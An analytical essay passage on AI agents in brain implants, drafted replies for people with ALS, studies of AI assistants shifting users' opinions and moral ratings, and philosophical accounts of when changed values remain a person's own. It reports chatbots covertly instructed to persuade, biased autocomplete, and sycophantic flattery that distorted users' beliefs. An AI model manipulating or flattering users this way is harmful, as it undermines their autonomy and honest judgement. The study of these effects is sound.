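In shared control, software infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2025 with an AI "copilot" for people wearing electrode caps. With the copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at nearly four times the previous rate and used a robotic arm to move blocks, which the participant could not do without it. The aim remains the user's own as long as the software guesses it correctly. If the user wants the glass behind the cup and the software infers that the cup is the goal, the user has to correct it.

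Neuralink has gone further in a demonstration with a man named Kenneth, who has had ALS for seven years. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), describes how he imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an agent based on the chatbot Grok takes over his computer and carries it out. In the demonstration, it opened YouTube. Neuralink's engineers built this and seven other new features during three days at his home. The company chose what to show, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the agent gets a task wrong.

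According to 凤凰网, doing a task by cursor can take dozens or even hundreds of small commands, and the user has to watch throughout, whereas the agent needs only one request. This saves effort, which matters because controlling a machine by thought is tiring. Caspar's volunteers rated their mental fatigue at about 6 out of 10 after using the robotic hand and 3 after using their own. But each small command also gave the user a chance to stop or reconsider. Losing those chances matters little if Kenneth asks for a video. If he asked the agent to answer an invitation from his brother, it might have to decide how warm the reply should be and what excuse to give.

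The imagined "Hey Neuralink" at least makes starting the agent a deliberate act. Kunz and colleagues studied a similar safeguard in 2025, after finding that the motor cortex carries traces of inner speech as well as attempted speech, so a decoder might pick up words its user never meant to say aloud. One of their solutions was a password that the user must imagine saying before the decoder starts. This protects private thoughts but doesn't affect what a chatbot adds once the user has begun.

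### Choosing among drafted replies

Some speech implants aim only to reproduce the user's own words. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has used one from the University of California, Davis independently for two years and works full time. PsyPost's *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer* reports that he has produced more than 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and that in controlled tests he rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. The 92% is compatible with the 99% if the latter refers to words. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so one wrong word in every hundred would put a mistake in roughly one sentence in ten.

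Harrell can rate his sentences because he knows what he was trying to say. It is less clear that Bradford Smith, the Neuralink user who drafts replies with Grok, can do the same. According to CIOTechOutlook's *Third Neuralink patient communicates despite being nonverbal with ALS*, Smith uses an app that listens to a conversation, suggests replies, and speaks the one he picks in a copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked the app's suggestion, a bouquet of carrots. He says the app is not perfect "but it keeps me in the conversation".

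In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann quotes Smith on his social media posts: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft." That is reasonable, since people often pass on jokes they didn't invent. But an accuracy score like Harrell's would mean little for the reply about carrots, because Smith may have had no sentence in mind before he saw the options.

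The choice of reply matters more when it concerns what the user wants. Suppose Nora's father can no longer speak and uses an app like Smith's. Nora asks whether he would mind if she worked this Sunday. He wants to say, "I do mind a little, but take the shift, and come on Monday and bring the crossword." The app offers him "Go ahead, I'll be fine," "I'd be terribly hurt," and "How much does the shift pay?" Typing his own answer at ten words a minute would take nearly two minutes, and Nora is waiting, so he picks the first.

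He chose for a reason, and he could have rejected all three replies. But Nora hears, in her father's voice, that he will be fine. She doesn't learn that he minds, neither of them mentions Monday, and next time she may not ask. If the app learns from his choices, it will offer him more easy-going replies, and he might eventually think of himself as a man who doesn't mind being alone on Sundays. That last step is speculative, though the experiments on healthy people who write with AI are relevant to it.

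His sense of agency could remain intact, because he selected a reply, the app spoke it at once, and the output matched his intention. However, he formed that intention only after seeing the list, and it replaced a better one. Slow typing only partly justifies the app's approach, because he could have typed "mind" and "Monday" in about 12 seconds, which would have been enough for the app to draft a reply much closer to what he had first wanted to say.

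### Ability and aim

An implant can extend what a person is able to do while reducing his part in deciding what to do. During the visit when the engineers connected Grok, Kenneth phoned his wife for the first time in seven years, and the implant turned the words he was trying to say into sound. He decided to call her, and he decided what to say. A system that drafted his side of the call might have made it quicker and smoother, but his wife would have heard less of what he had to tell her.

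New abilities can also change a person's aims without anyone else choosing the new aims. Patient 6 said the seizure warnings changed her as a person, and Gilbert and colleagues think the warnings affected her aspirations. The device forecast seizures but didn't suggest how to live, so any new plans she made were her own in a way that a reply from a list may not be.

Someone in Smith's position could fairly object that the alternative to a drafted reply is often silence, because a reply that arrives two minutes late may be useless. Over an evening with friends, he may influence the conversation more with Grok's drafts than without them, even if each sentence is a little less his own. This objection is convincing for jokes and small talk, but it is much weaker when a doctor asks whether he wants to go on a ventilator, because the doctor can wait while he types.

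## Do AI assistants change their users' values?

AI assistants can change what people think about political and moral questions, sometimes within minutes and usually without their noticing. Researchers don't yet know whether assistants also change people's values. Most experiments measure something narrower than a value, and the few studies that follow people for weeks or months measure other things.

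Changes narrower than a change in values are often changes in attitude. An attitude is a view for or against something in particular, such as the death penalty. Nora might come to favour extra pay for Sunday shifts because she has learned how short-staffed the hospital wards are, and still put family before money. A moral judgement, such as a harsh view of a manager who promotes his nephew, is closer to a value, but it also concerns a single case. To show that a value had changed, researchers would have to find the same shift across many cases and find it again months later.

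How the influence works also matters. Someone may have instructed the assistant to persuade. Its training may have given it an unintended bias. It may flatter its users by agreeing with what they already think, or they may come to depend on it and turn to other people less.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant biased for or against it. Waldron reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that people who used the assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

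In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another saw pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could accept them with the tab key. A third read the assistant's arguments as a list, then wrote without suggestions. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

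On that scale, 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. The average would move by half a point if half the people moved one point, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes. That is a lot for a few minutes of typing, though an average doesn't show whether many people moved a little or a few moved a lot.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with the biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while people who wrote alone did not.

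About three-quarters of participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Even the 30% or so in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions shifted in favour of testing. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than the main comparison. But people who reject every argument for testing are presumably more likely to dislike it, which should make such a shift harder to find.

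Williams-Ceci's team also tried warning people that the assistant was biased, some before they wrote and others afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that neither warning helped.

Warnings have reduced AI's influence in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the view most economists hold. It persuaded them less when they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that made systematic mistakes, and a warning made them less likely to adopt those mistakes.

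Perhaps a warning is easier to act on when the AI makes a separate statement that the user can reject than when it suggests words in the middle of the user's own sentence. Telling people that a model favours their political opponents also gives them a motive to resist, which a general warning about bias may not. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

In the writing experiments, the researchers built in the bias on purpose, but a commercial assistant could favour one side without anyone having planned it. People can also pick up a bias that nobody argues for. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, volunteers judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the algorithm's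 was different, and their own judgements became more biased. Judging faces has little to do with values, but the volunteers picked up the bias even though they saw no reasons for the algorithm's answers.

### How a suggestion becomes an opinion

The most likely explanation for the writing results is self-persuasion, in which people tend to find arguments more convincing when they have produced or developed them themselves. Williams-Ceci describes three ways this could happen. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or recall the assistant's arguments more easily afterwards. Her experiments were not designed to distinguish between these.

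In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, and replayed each person's session during the interview to study how they wrote. Suggestions appeared whenever writers paused for about two seconds, often while they were working out what to say. The writers then read the suggestion, decided whether they agreed, and if so kept it and added an example or some wording of their own. The interviewees felt fully in control because they could edit anything.

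Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading and judging suggestions. For each suggestion writers saw on a topic, their essays contained about 4.4 more words on that topic, nearly two of which they had written themselves.

The last two figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued what the writer had begun. Someone who started writing about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. But the assistant evidently did influence what people wrote about, since those with a critical assistant wrote about different topics from those with a favourable one, and the writers' own starting points cannot easily explain the difference.

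It is less certain that writing about those topics changed their opinions, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not strictly causal. The weaker effect of the list in Williams-Ceci's experiment supports self-persuasion, but people read the list earlier, and its arguments were not tailored to what they were writing. A better test would show everyone the same suggestions at the same moments and have only half the participants develop the ideas in their own words.

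If self-persuasion is the explanation, help that people adapt may influence them more than help they accept unchanged. Suppose an assistant drafts Nora's excuse about her career, and she adds that the ward manager is counting on her. The whole excuse becomes easier to believe because that detail is true and she supplied it. Her father picks "Go ahead, I'll be fine" from a list and adds nothing, so he has less chance to persuade himself. However, the experiments concerned public issues on which many people have no firm opinion, and Nora may be harder to influence about her own family.

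### Moral judgements after a chat

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether AI assistants change their users' values, but its data don't fully support the claim in its title.

Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and had secret instructions to change the person's rating. For the other four, it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again. The table gives average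 ratings for the 26 of these 47 with whom the chatbot had argued for higher ratings on some scenarios and lower ratings on others.

| | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The chatbot's instructions make these figures hard to interpret. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below, so it nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who rates a scenario 3 may well have given it a lower number than she usually would, and will probably rate it a little higher next time. The average for the neutral scenarios hardly moved, but that doesn't rule out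 regression to the mean, because falls in high first ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out.

Teng and colleagues address this in their supplement by splitting the neutral scenarios according to their first rating. Just after the chat, neither the high nor the low neutral ratings had changed significantly, while the ratings of the discussed scenarios had. This is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect. But discussing the manager for five minutes made people reconsider him, which could by itself make an extreme rating more moderate. People who had talked about cats had no reason to reconsider him and could repeat their earlier rating. A chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side would have been a better control.

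The supplement does not establish that the effect lasted. It compares the ratings just after the chat with those before it and those two weeks later, but never compares the first ratings with the last. Between the second and third ratings, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell (p = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion persisted, but it also means that the difference between the conditions shrank. The low ratings in the neutral condition rose, though there the difference between conditions was not significant (p = 0.120). Comparing the total change over the two weeks in both conditions would show how much of the chatbot's effect remained, and the researchers already have the data to do so.

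Their overall index of persuasion was still higher for the discussed scenarios after two weeks (p = 0.043), but it has the same problem. Movement towards the middle counts as successful persuasion for those scenarios, while rises and falls cancel out for the neutral ones.

The effect sizes are also almost certainly mislabelled. Teng and colleagues report Cohen's d, which here should be the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of how much they varied between people. For the stricter judgements they give 1.58 just after the chat and 2.27 two weeks later. With 26 people, a d of 2.27 would produce a p-value far below one in a million, but the reported p-value is 0.008. That p-value fits if 2.27 is the standard deviation. Dividing the average rise of 1.48 points by 2.27 gives a d of about 0.65, compared with about 0.8 just after the chat. For the more lenient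 judgements, the same calculation gives about 0.5 both times. People's changes varied more after two weeks, but these recalculated effect sizes don't support the claim that the effect grew stronger. They would still be substantial if regression to the mean did not contribute to them.

Even a lasting change in these ratings might not be a change in values. The chatbot had instructions to bring up considerations such as foreseeable harm or the pressure the wrongdoer was under. Someone who comes to think the manager was under pressure at home may judge him less harshly but disapprove of favouritism as much as before. Participants also rated the same eight scenarios each time, so the experiment cannot show whether greater leniency towards the manager would extend to a new case of favouritism. The chatbot's overall effect on ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved was small at first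 and had disappeared two weeks later.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it.

### Flattery and moral verdicts in real conversations

An assistant can influence its users by flattering them, even if it hasn't been instructed to persuade them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng's team in which advice that sided too readily with the user made people less willing to act considerately in conflicts with others. For example, a user who complains that her father is being unreasonable might be told that her feelings are completely valid, and then be less inclined to call him and make up.

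*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The research team included Anthropic staff. Another Claude model rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four levels, so rates based on these ratings are approximate.

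About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Fewer, but still more than one in 10,000, had a severe potential to distort value judgements, meaning that the user systematically left moral judgement to the assistant. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, received a confident verdict, and seldom argued with it.

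Flattering agreement was the most common way conversations could distort users' beliefs. The user voiced a suspicion or made a grand claim about themselves, the assistant emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the answer. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which is a problem for developers who train on such ratings.

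Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which Claude had distorted a user's value judgements.

This last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the method could detect such a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. To regret a message, a user must still know what she would rather have said, so one who had adopted the assistant's standards would have nothing to regret. The researchers also rated each conversation separately, so they could not have seen a change that took months.

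### Weeks and months of use

Studies that follow the same people over time mostly concern dependence. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) describes a trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human.

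Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing AI to confide in rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Nearly all the change came from people who had talked about personal or freely chosen topics. In the personal group, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while in the non-personal group it went from 20.2% to 19.0%. Getting used to ChatGPT was therefore not enough to change whom people preferred to confide in.

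More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, mostly because they skipped tasks or surveys. The personal and non-personal groups' preferences also differed by 11 percentage points before the first conversation, which is more than random assignment would usually produce in groups of this size. People may have dropped out of the groups at different rates. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial preference, but not for the reasons people dropped out.

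A change in beliefs may explain a preference for confiding in an AI, which is not itself a value. In two shorter experiments by the same team, people who talked to an AI about an emotional experience for five minutes found it more supportive than they had expected, even if they had asked for a human. Nora could discover that a chatbot is a good listener and use it on bad evenings without caring less about her father. If she then stopped ringing him, she might eventually care less about their conversations, but Shi and colleagues recorded only whom people said they would choose to talk to, not whom they actually talked to.

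Flattery and dependence may also reinforce each other. The more often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings during the month, the more likely they were to choose AI at the end. People who talk more about their feelings invite more validation, so this correlation does not show that validation caused the preference.

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether an assistant has more influence when it has personal information about its user. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships. One version had no personal information, another had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice. Personal information did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, and at first they were less willing to take advice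 from the versions instructed to personalise their answers.

This is some evidence against the European Group on Ethics' concern about influence tailored to the individual, though five days is a short time. The effects common to all groups are harder to interpret. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the study cannot separate the effects of the conversations from those of answering similar questions every day.

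Participants also became more accepting of people who seek friendship from chatbots or tell them intimate things. Opinions about what is acceptable are closer to values than ratings of usefulness are. But the opinions were only about chatbots, and the researchers measured them right after the fifth session.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports the longest follow-up, a survey of 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which many had used AI for emotional and social purposes. The experiment had found more attachment to the AI but no increase in dependence. A year later, people who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI were more likely to find their use hard to control, especially if they used it to manage their feelings. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so some people may already have had the problem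 when they described their motives.

Problematic use can also occur without value drift, and someone who consults a chatbot for only ten minutes a day may gradually come to want different things from life. None of these studies measured people's values before and after months of use, so they could not have detected such a change.

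## When is a changed value still the person's own?

If months of using an AI assistant changed someone's values, would the new values still be her own? Philosophers have proposed tests based on how she now regards a value, how she acquired it, how well it fits with her other values, and what place it has in her life story. The same value can count as her own under one test but not under another.

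Lena, a hypothetical translator, kept Thursday evenings free for three old friends for years, and once turned down a well-paid job to stay with one of them during the week of that friend's divorce. Then she began to plan her weeks with an AI assistant. It listed her deadlines each morning, drafted apologies when she cancelled a Thursday, and sent her a report every Friday with the number of pages she had finished. A year later, she translates nearly twice as much and sees her friends every couple of months. She now cares less about friendship and more about output, and she says she is glad.

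### Is she still the same person?

Ruth might say that Lena has become a different person. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, distinguishes two things this could mean. One is a change in numerical identity, which would mean that Lena is no longer the same individual as before. The other is a change in narrative identity, the beliefs, values and desires that make her who she is.

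Lena remains numerically the same individual after the change. Biological theories require only that she is still the same living human animal. Derek Parfit's psychological theory requires overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and desires, and from each day to the next she must keep at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone keeps. One attachment that weakens over a year leaves her far above that threshold. This matters because the change can be good or bad for Lena only if she still exists to benefit or suffer from it.

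The dispute is therefore about narrative identity, and people give moral traits special weight when they judge it. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people about imagined patients who had each lost something different, such as memories or moral conscience. People thought losing the conscience changed the patient's identity most. In a 2015 study, Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS. Relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become someone else if the patient's moral character had changed, while memory loss made no measurable difference.

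Loyalty to friends is close to a moral trait, so these results may explain why Ruth finds the change so striking. But they concern how people perceive identity, and that perception has a known bias. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) cites a review by Newman and colleagues, who found that people tend to assign good traits, especially morally good ones, to a person's "true self". If Ruth thinks loyalty is better than productivity, she will probably see the loyal Lena as the real one, even if Lena was loyal only because she was afraid of being alone.

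### Wanting to be moved by it

The best-known account of what makes a desire someone's own comes from a 1971 paper by Harry Frankfurt. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain it using his example of two addicts, who both want the drug and take it. The unwilling addict also wants not to be moved by this craving, so he acts against his own will. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. Frankfurt calls the wish to be moved by a particular desire a second-order volition.

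Frankfurt (2005) says in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* that people make a desire their own by identifying with it. Even weary resignation counts as identifying, and people usually identify with their desires without noticing. The exceptions are desires that a person rejects as alien. Frankfurt imagines a loving father who suddenly feels an urge to kill his son. The father is horrified by the urge, and Frankfurt thinks it doesn't give him even a weak reason to act.

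On Frankfurt's view, where a desire came from is irrelevant. "What counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves," he writes. Lena easily meets this standard, because she wants to work and is pleased to be someone who wants it. Frankfurt also holds that things, including close friends, are important to a person only because of what she cares about. So if Lena cares less about Ruth, Ruth has become less important to her, and Lena has not overlooked anything.

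Frankfurt's account of caring does give the earlier Lena grounds for complaint. He thinks someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, and regards it as a lapse if the desire fades through neglect. When Lena kept her Thursdays free, she was committed to caring about them in the future, so by her standards at the time she has lapsed. But she no longer feels that she has, and Frankfurt treats her present attitude as decisive.

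It is also unclear why a second-order volition should have more authority than the desire it concerns. One could ask whether Lena wants that volition, and so on without end. Scanlon points out that Frankfurt raised a similar question in later articles and came to rely on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with her attitudes. But a person may be wholehearted because nothing reminds her of the alternative. If the assistant's morning list had included "Ruth's birthday", Lena might have felt torn.

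### How she came to have it

Critics of Frankfurt often imagine psychological twins. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) describes two people with the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while a neurologist implanted them in the other against her will. Weimer thinks only the first twin holds her values autonomously. Since the twins' present minds don't differ, he concludes that their histories must matter.

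Frankfurt was willing to treat the twins alike. He said that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then as far as his moral responsibility is concerned, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in a review of Alfred Mele's *Manipulated Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Mele thinks that how the person got that way does matter, and the reviewer agrees with him.

John Christman proposed a historical test of autonomy in 1991, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). Under this test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold: she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had; her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection; and her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

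Lena paid no attention to how her priorities were changing, so Christman's test depends on how she would have reacted if she had. If someone had pointed out in February that the Friday report counted pages but not evenings with friends, and that she had begun to feel guilty about a slow week but not about a cancelled Thursday, she would have been alarmed and changed the settings. Judged by that reaction, her new priorities fail the test. But if she had learned the same thing in October, she might have shrugged, because her standards were changing along with her habits. The three conditions don't specify which reaction should count.

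Mele objected that a good history is not enough. In his example, an addiction researcher named Alice makes herself crave heroin to study the experience. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. Although she acquired it autonomously, she no longer governs herself in having it. Mele therefore proposed that a person keeps a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so. Lena meets this condition because she sees no reason to change back.

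In later work, which Weimer summarises, Mele added a condition about origins. Roughly, a person does not hold a value authentically if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and left her practically unable to shed it. That describes the implanted twin well, but probably not Lena. She read the drafts before she sent them, and a few months of regular Thursdays might revive her old feelings. So philosophers who agree that history matters could disagree about her.

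### Fitting the rest of what she values

Pugh and colleagues want to allow for radical change without treating whatever a person currently endorses as authentic. In their view, a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs she holds that fit together. A change of values is authentic if it makes sense to her in light of other values that she held before the change and keeps throughout it. They compare this to rebuilding a raft at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank but must stand on the others while they do it.

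Their example is Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised. This changes him because he already dreads such an end, which gives him a reason of his own to stop being a miser. If he had been indifferent to it, his sudden generosity would have made no sense to him.

Whether Lena's change passes the test depends on why it happened. Perhaps she had always wanted to translate a great novel, and realised she would never finish one if she kept giving up her evenings. An old value would then explain her new priorities. Or perhaps she stopped thinking about her friends because nothing in her week reminded her of them. Her old love of good work would then explain why she works more, but not why she cares less about Ruth, so that part of the change would fail the test.

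Pugh and colleagues accept that consent can make even a direct change to the brain intelligible. For example, a woman with anorexia might agree to deep brain stimulation because she wants to be rid of her desire to stay thin. Lena signed up for the assistant because she wanted help with deadlines. That wish explains her higher output, but it doesn't explain why she cares less about her friends, which she never asked for.

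The test is open to abuse, because most people can find some older value to justify their current position, and a language model can find one in seconds. Pugh and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that the new outlook be traceable through a series of changes that each made sense to the person at the time. This makes the person's history relevant again. To apply the test properly, someone would have to find out whether Lena's ambition to translate a novel led her to give up her Thursdays or occurred to her afterwards as an excuse.

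### A life story with other people in it

Marya Schechtman holds that people make themselves who they are through the stories they use to understand their lives. Pugh describes two constraints she sets on these stories. A person must be able to explain why her story runs as it does, and the story must agree with basic facts about people and the world. Lena might say that she used to let other people take up her time and then decided to put her work first. If she never made that decision, the second constraint rules that story out. She could revise it and say that she drifted into working more and found that it suited her.

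De Haan and colleagues think these constraints are too loose, because incompatible stories can meet both. "The stimulator did this" and "this is who I really am" may each fit everything a patient knows. They add that a convincing story is not enough for someone who wants to avoid deceiving herself.

In *Losing Meaning*, Leuenberger (2021) is more concerned with meaning than with coherence. She discusses Sam, whose depression lifted on the antidepressant Prozac. He also lost his rough edges and his interest in pornographic videos, and a style he had defended for years now looked to him like a symptom. A chemical explanation kept his life story coherent, but it made part of his past seem meaningless. Leuenberger thinks such a loss of meaning is more likely when a change is sudden, its physical cause is obvious and the person had little part in bringing it about.

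Lena's change was slow, its causes were hard to see, and she took part in it every day. She will easily come up with a story full of reasons for it, whether or not those reasons did much to cause it. The change could still lose its meaning for her later, for example if she found out that the Friday report counted pages only because that was the default setting.

Other philosophers emphasise that nobody writes such a story alone. Françoise Baylis argues that people form their identities in their relationships and keep revising them. On her view, a treatment threatens someone's identity only if it leaves them unable to contribute meaningfully to authoring their own life. Sara Goering and colleagues take a similar view of agency, and suggest that a brain implant could come to support it, as friends and family already do. *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*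 found that relatives were vital in helping patients make sense of their new experiences, even when the changes were expected and welcome.

Lena's friends would normally question her story. Ruth could tell her, "You never used to talk about us as if we were appointments." But Lena now sees Ruth six times a year and has lost touch with the people best placed to challenge her, while the assistant will help her tell the story at any hour. A relational theorist has good reason to be suspicious of a story that has gone unchallenged because of this.

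Pugh worries that if other people help determine which values are really someone's own, they may pick the ones they approve of. For example, the parents of a man who leaves their church may say for the rest of their lives that he is not himself. Ruth can offer evidence about Lena that Lena has forgotten, but Ruth's judgment may be biased because she misses her Thursdays.

### When the change alters the judge

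For Frankfurt, Lena's gladness is enough to make the changed value her own. It also helps her meet Mele's condition for keeping a value and tell the kind of story Schechtman describes. Her gladness would normally be good evidence that the change was right for her. If a friend moved to another city and was still glad a year later, few people would doubt that the move had been right for her.

Lena may have undergone a self-ratifying change, one that also altered the standards she uses to judge it. When she asks herself whether it has been a good year, she thinks of the pages she has finished. By that measure it has been an excellent year, but she would not have used that measure before.

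Pugh and colleagues illustrate the problem with two effects of deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease. A 70-year-old man became hypersexual and demanded sex from his partner. Once satisfied, he returned to his normal self and was dismayed that he could not control his urges. His values had not changed, so he could weigh the urges against the relief from his symptoms. Other patients become apathetic. If an apathetic patient wants to continue the treatment because he no longer cares what he has lost, Pugh and colleagues think his preference should count for much less, especially if he says otherwise when the stimulation is off.

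Some invented figures illustrate how much less informative Lena's approval is if the change may also have altered her standards. Suppose people have good reason to regret half of all changes like hers. If her standards are intact, she might have a 95% chance of being glad about a good change and a 30% chance of being glad about a regrettable one. Her gladness then raises the probability that the change was good from 50% to 76%. But if a regrettable change would also have altered her standards, she might have a 90% chance of being glad about it. Her gladness would then raise the probability to only 51%, because approval is informative only if the person would probably have withheld it from a bad change.

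This doesn't make her gladness evidence that something has gone wrong. Someone who learns to play the violin also acquires new standards and uses them to judge that the lessons were worth it. A change in one value also doesn't corrupt all the others. Lena may still care about honesty as much as she ever did. If she found that the assistant, in its drafts, had told Ruth that Lena was ill on evenings when she was working, she could condemn that by a standard she has never given up.

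### Possible repairs

One remedy is to consult the person's earlier self. This is partly possible with deep brain stimulation because it can be switched off. Pugh and colleagues encourage patients to reflect on changes with the stimulation both on and off. Lena can't undo her year with the assistant, but she could reread her old letters or spend a month without it.

However, the earlier Lena didn't know what it was like to finish a novel she was proud of, so she might have rejected a life she would have loved. It is also unclear which earlier Lena to ask. At 22 she may have been fiercely ambitious and thought of friends as a distraction, and learned to value them only after an illness at 30. If last January's Lena outranks today's because she came first, then the 22-year-old outranks them both.

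Another repair is to ask what Lena would think if she knew how the change came about. Weimer describes a version of this that Christman later adopted, in which a value is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on the process that produced it. Weimer objects that Lena's present mind would determine her reaction, so this test has the same trouble with the psychological twins as Frankfurt's.

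Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, had already admitted two problems with his original test. Accidental factors can affect how someone would react in an imagined situation, and a person's view of a desire may differ from her view of how she acquired it. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. Similarly, Lena could resent the design of the Friday report and still be right to love her work.

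Even so, this repair is more practical for AI assistants than for most other influences, such as upbringing, because an assistant can keep a record. Lena could read through a year of suggestions and count how often Ruth came up. If the record didn't bother her, that would prove little, since her new standards might lead her to accept anything of the kind. If it appalled her despite those standards, that would be a strong sign that something had gone wrong.

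A third possibility is to require that the change came about through reasons the person could assess. Leuenberger distinguishes direct interventions, which act physically on the brain and bypass a person's mental faculties, from indirect ones, such as reading an article or talking to a friend. Under this requirement, a change of values that was merely a side effect of electrical brain stimulation would not count as the person's own. The requirement also explains why many people find such a change more disturbing than one that follows an argument.

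But an assistant is an indirect influence by this definition, and people who wrote with a biased assistant changed their opinions even though they could read, reject and edit every suggestion. Lena may have found a good reason in each message and still ended up with a distorted view, because the assistant gave her ten reasons to work and none to see Ruth. The requirement would have to cover the selection of reasons as well as their quality. The weekly page count also influenced her without giving her any reason.

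### School, love and religious conversion

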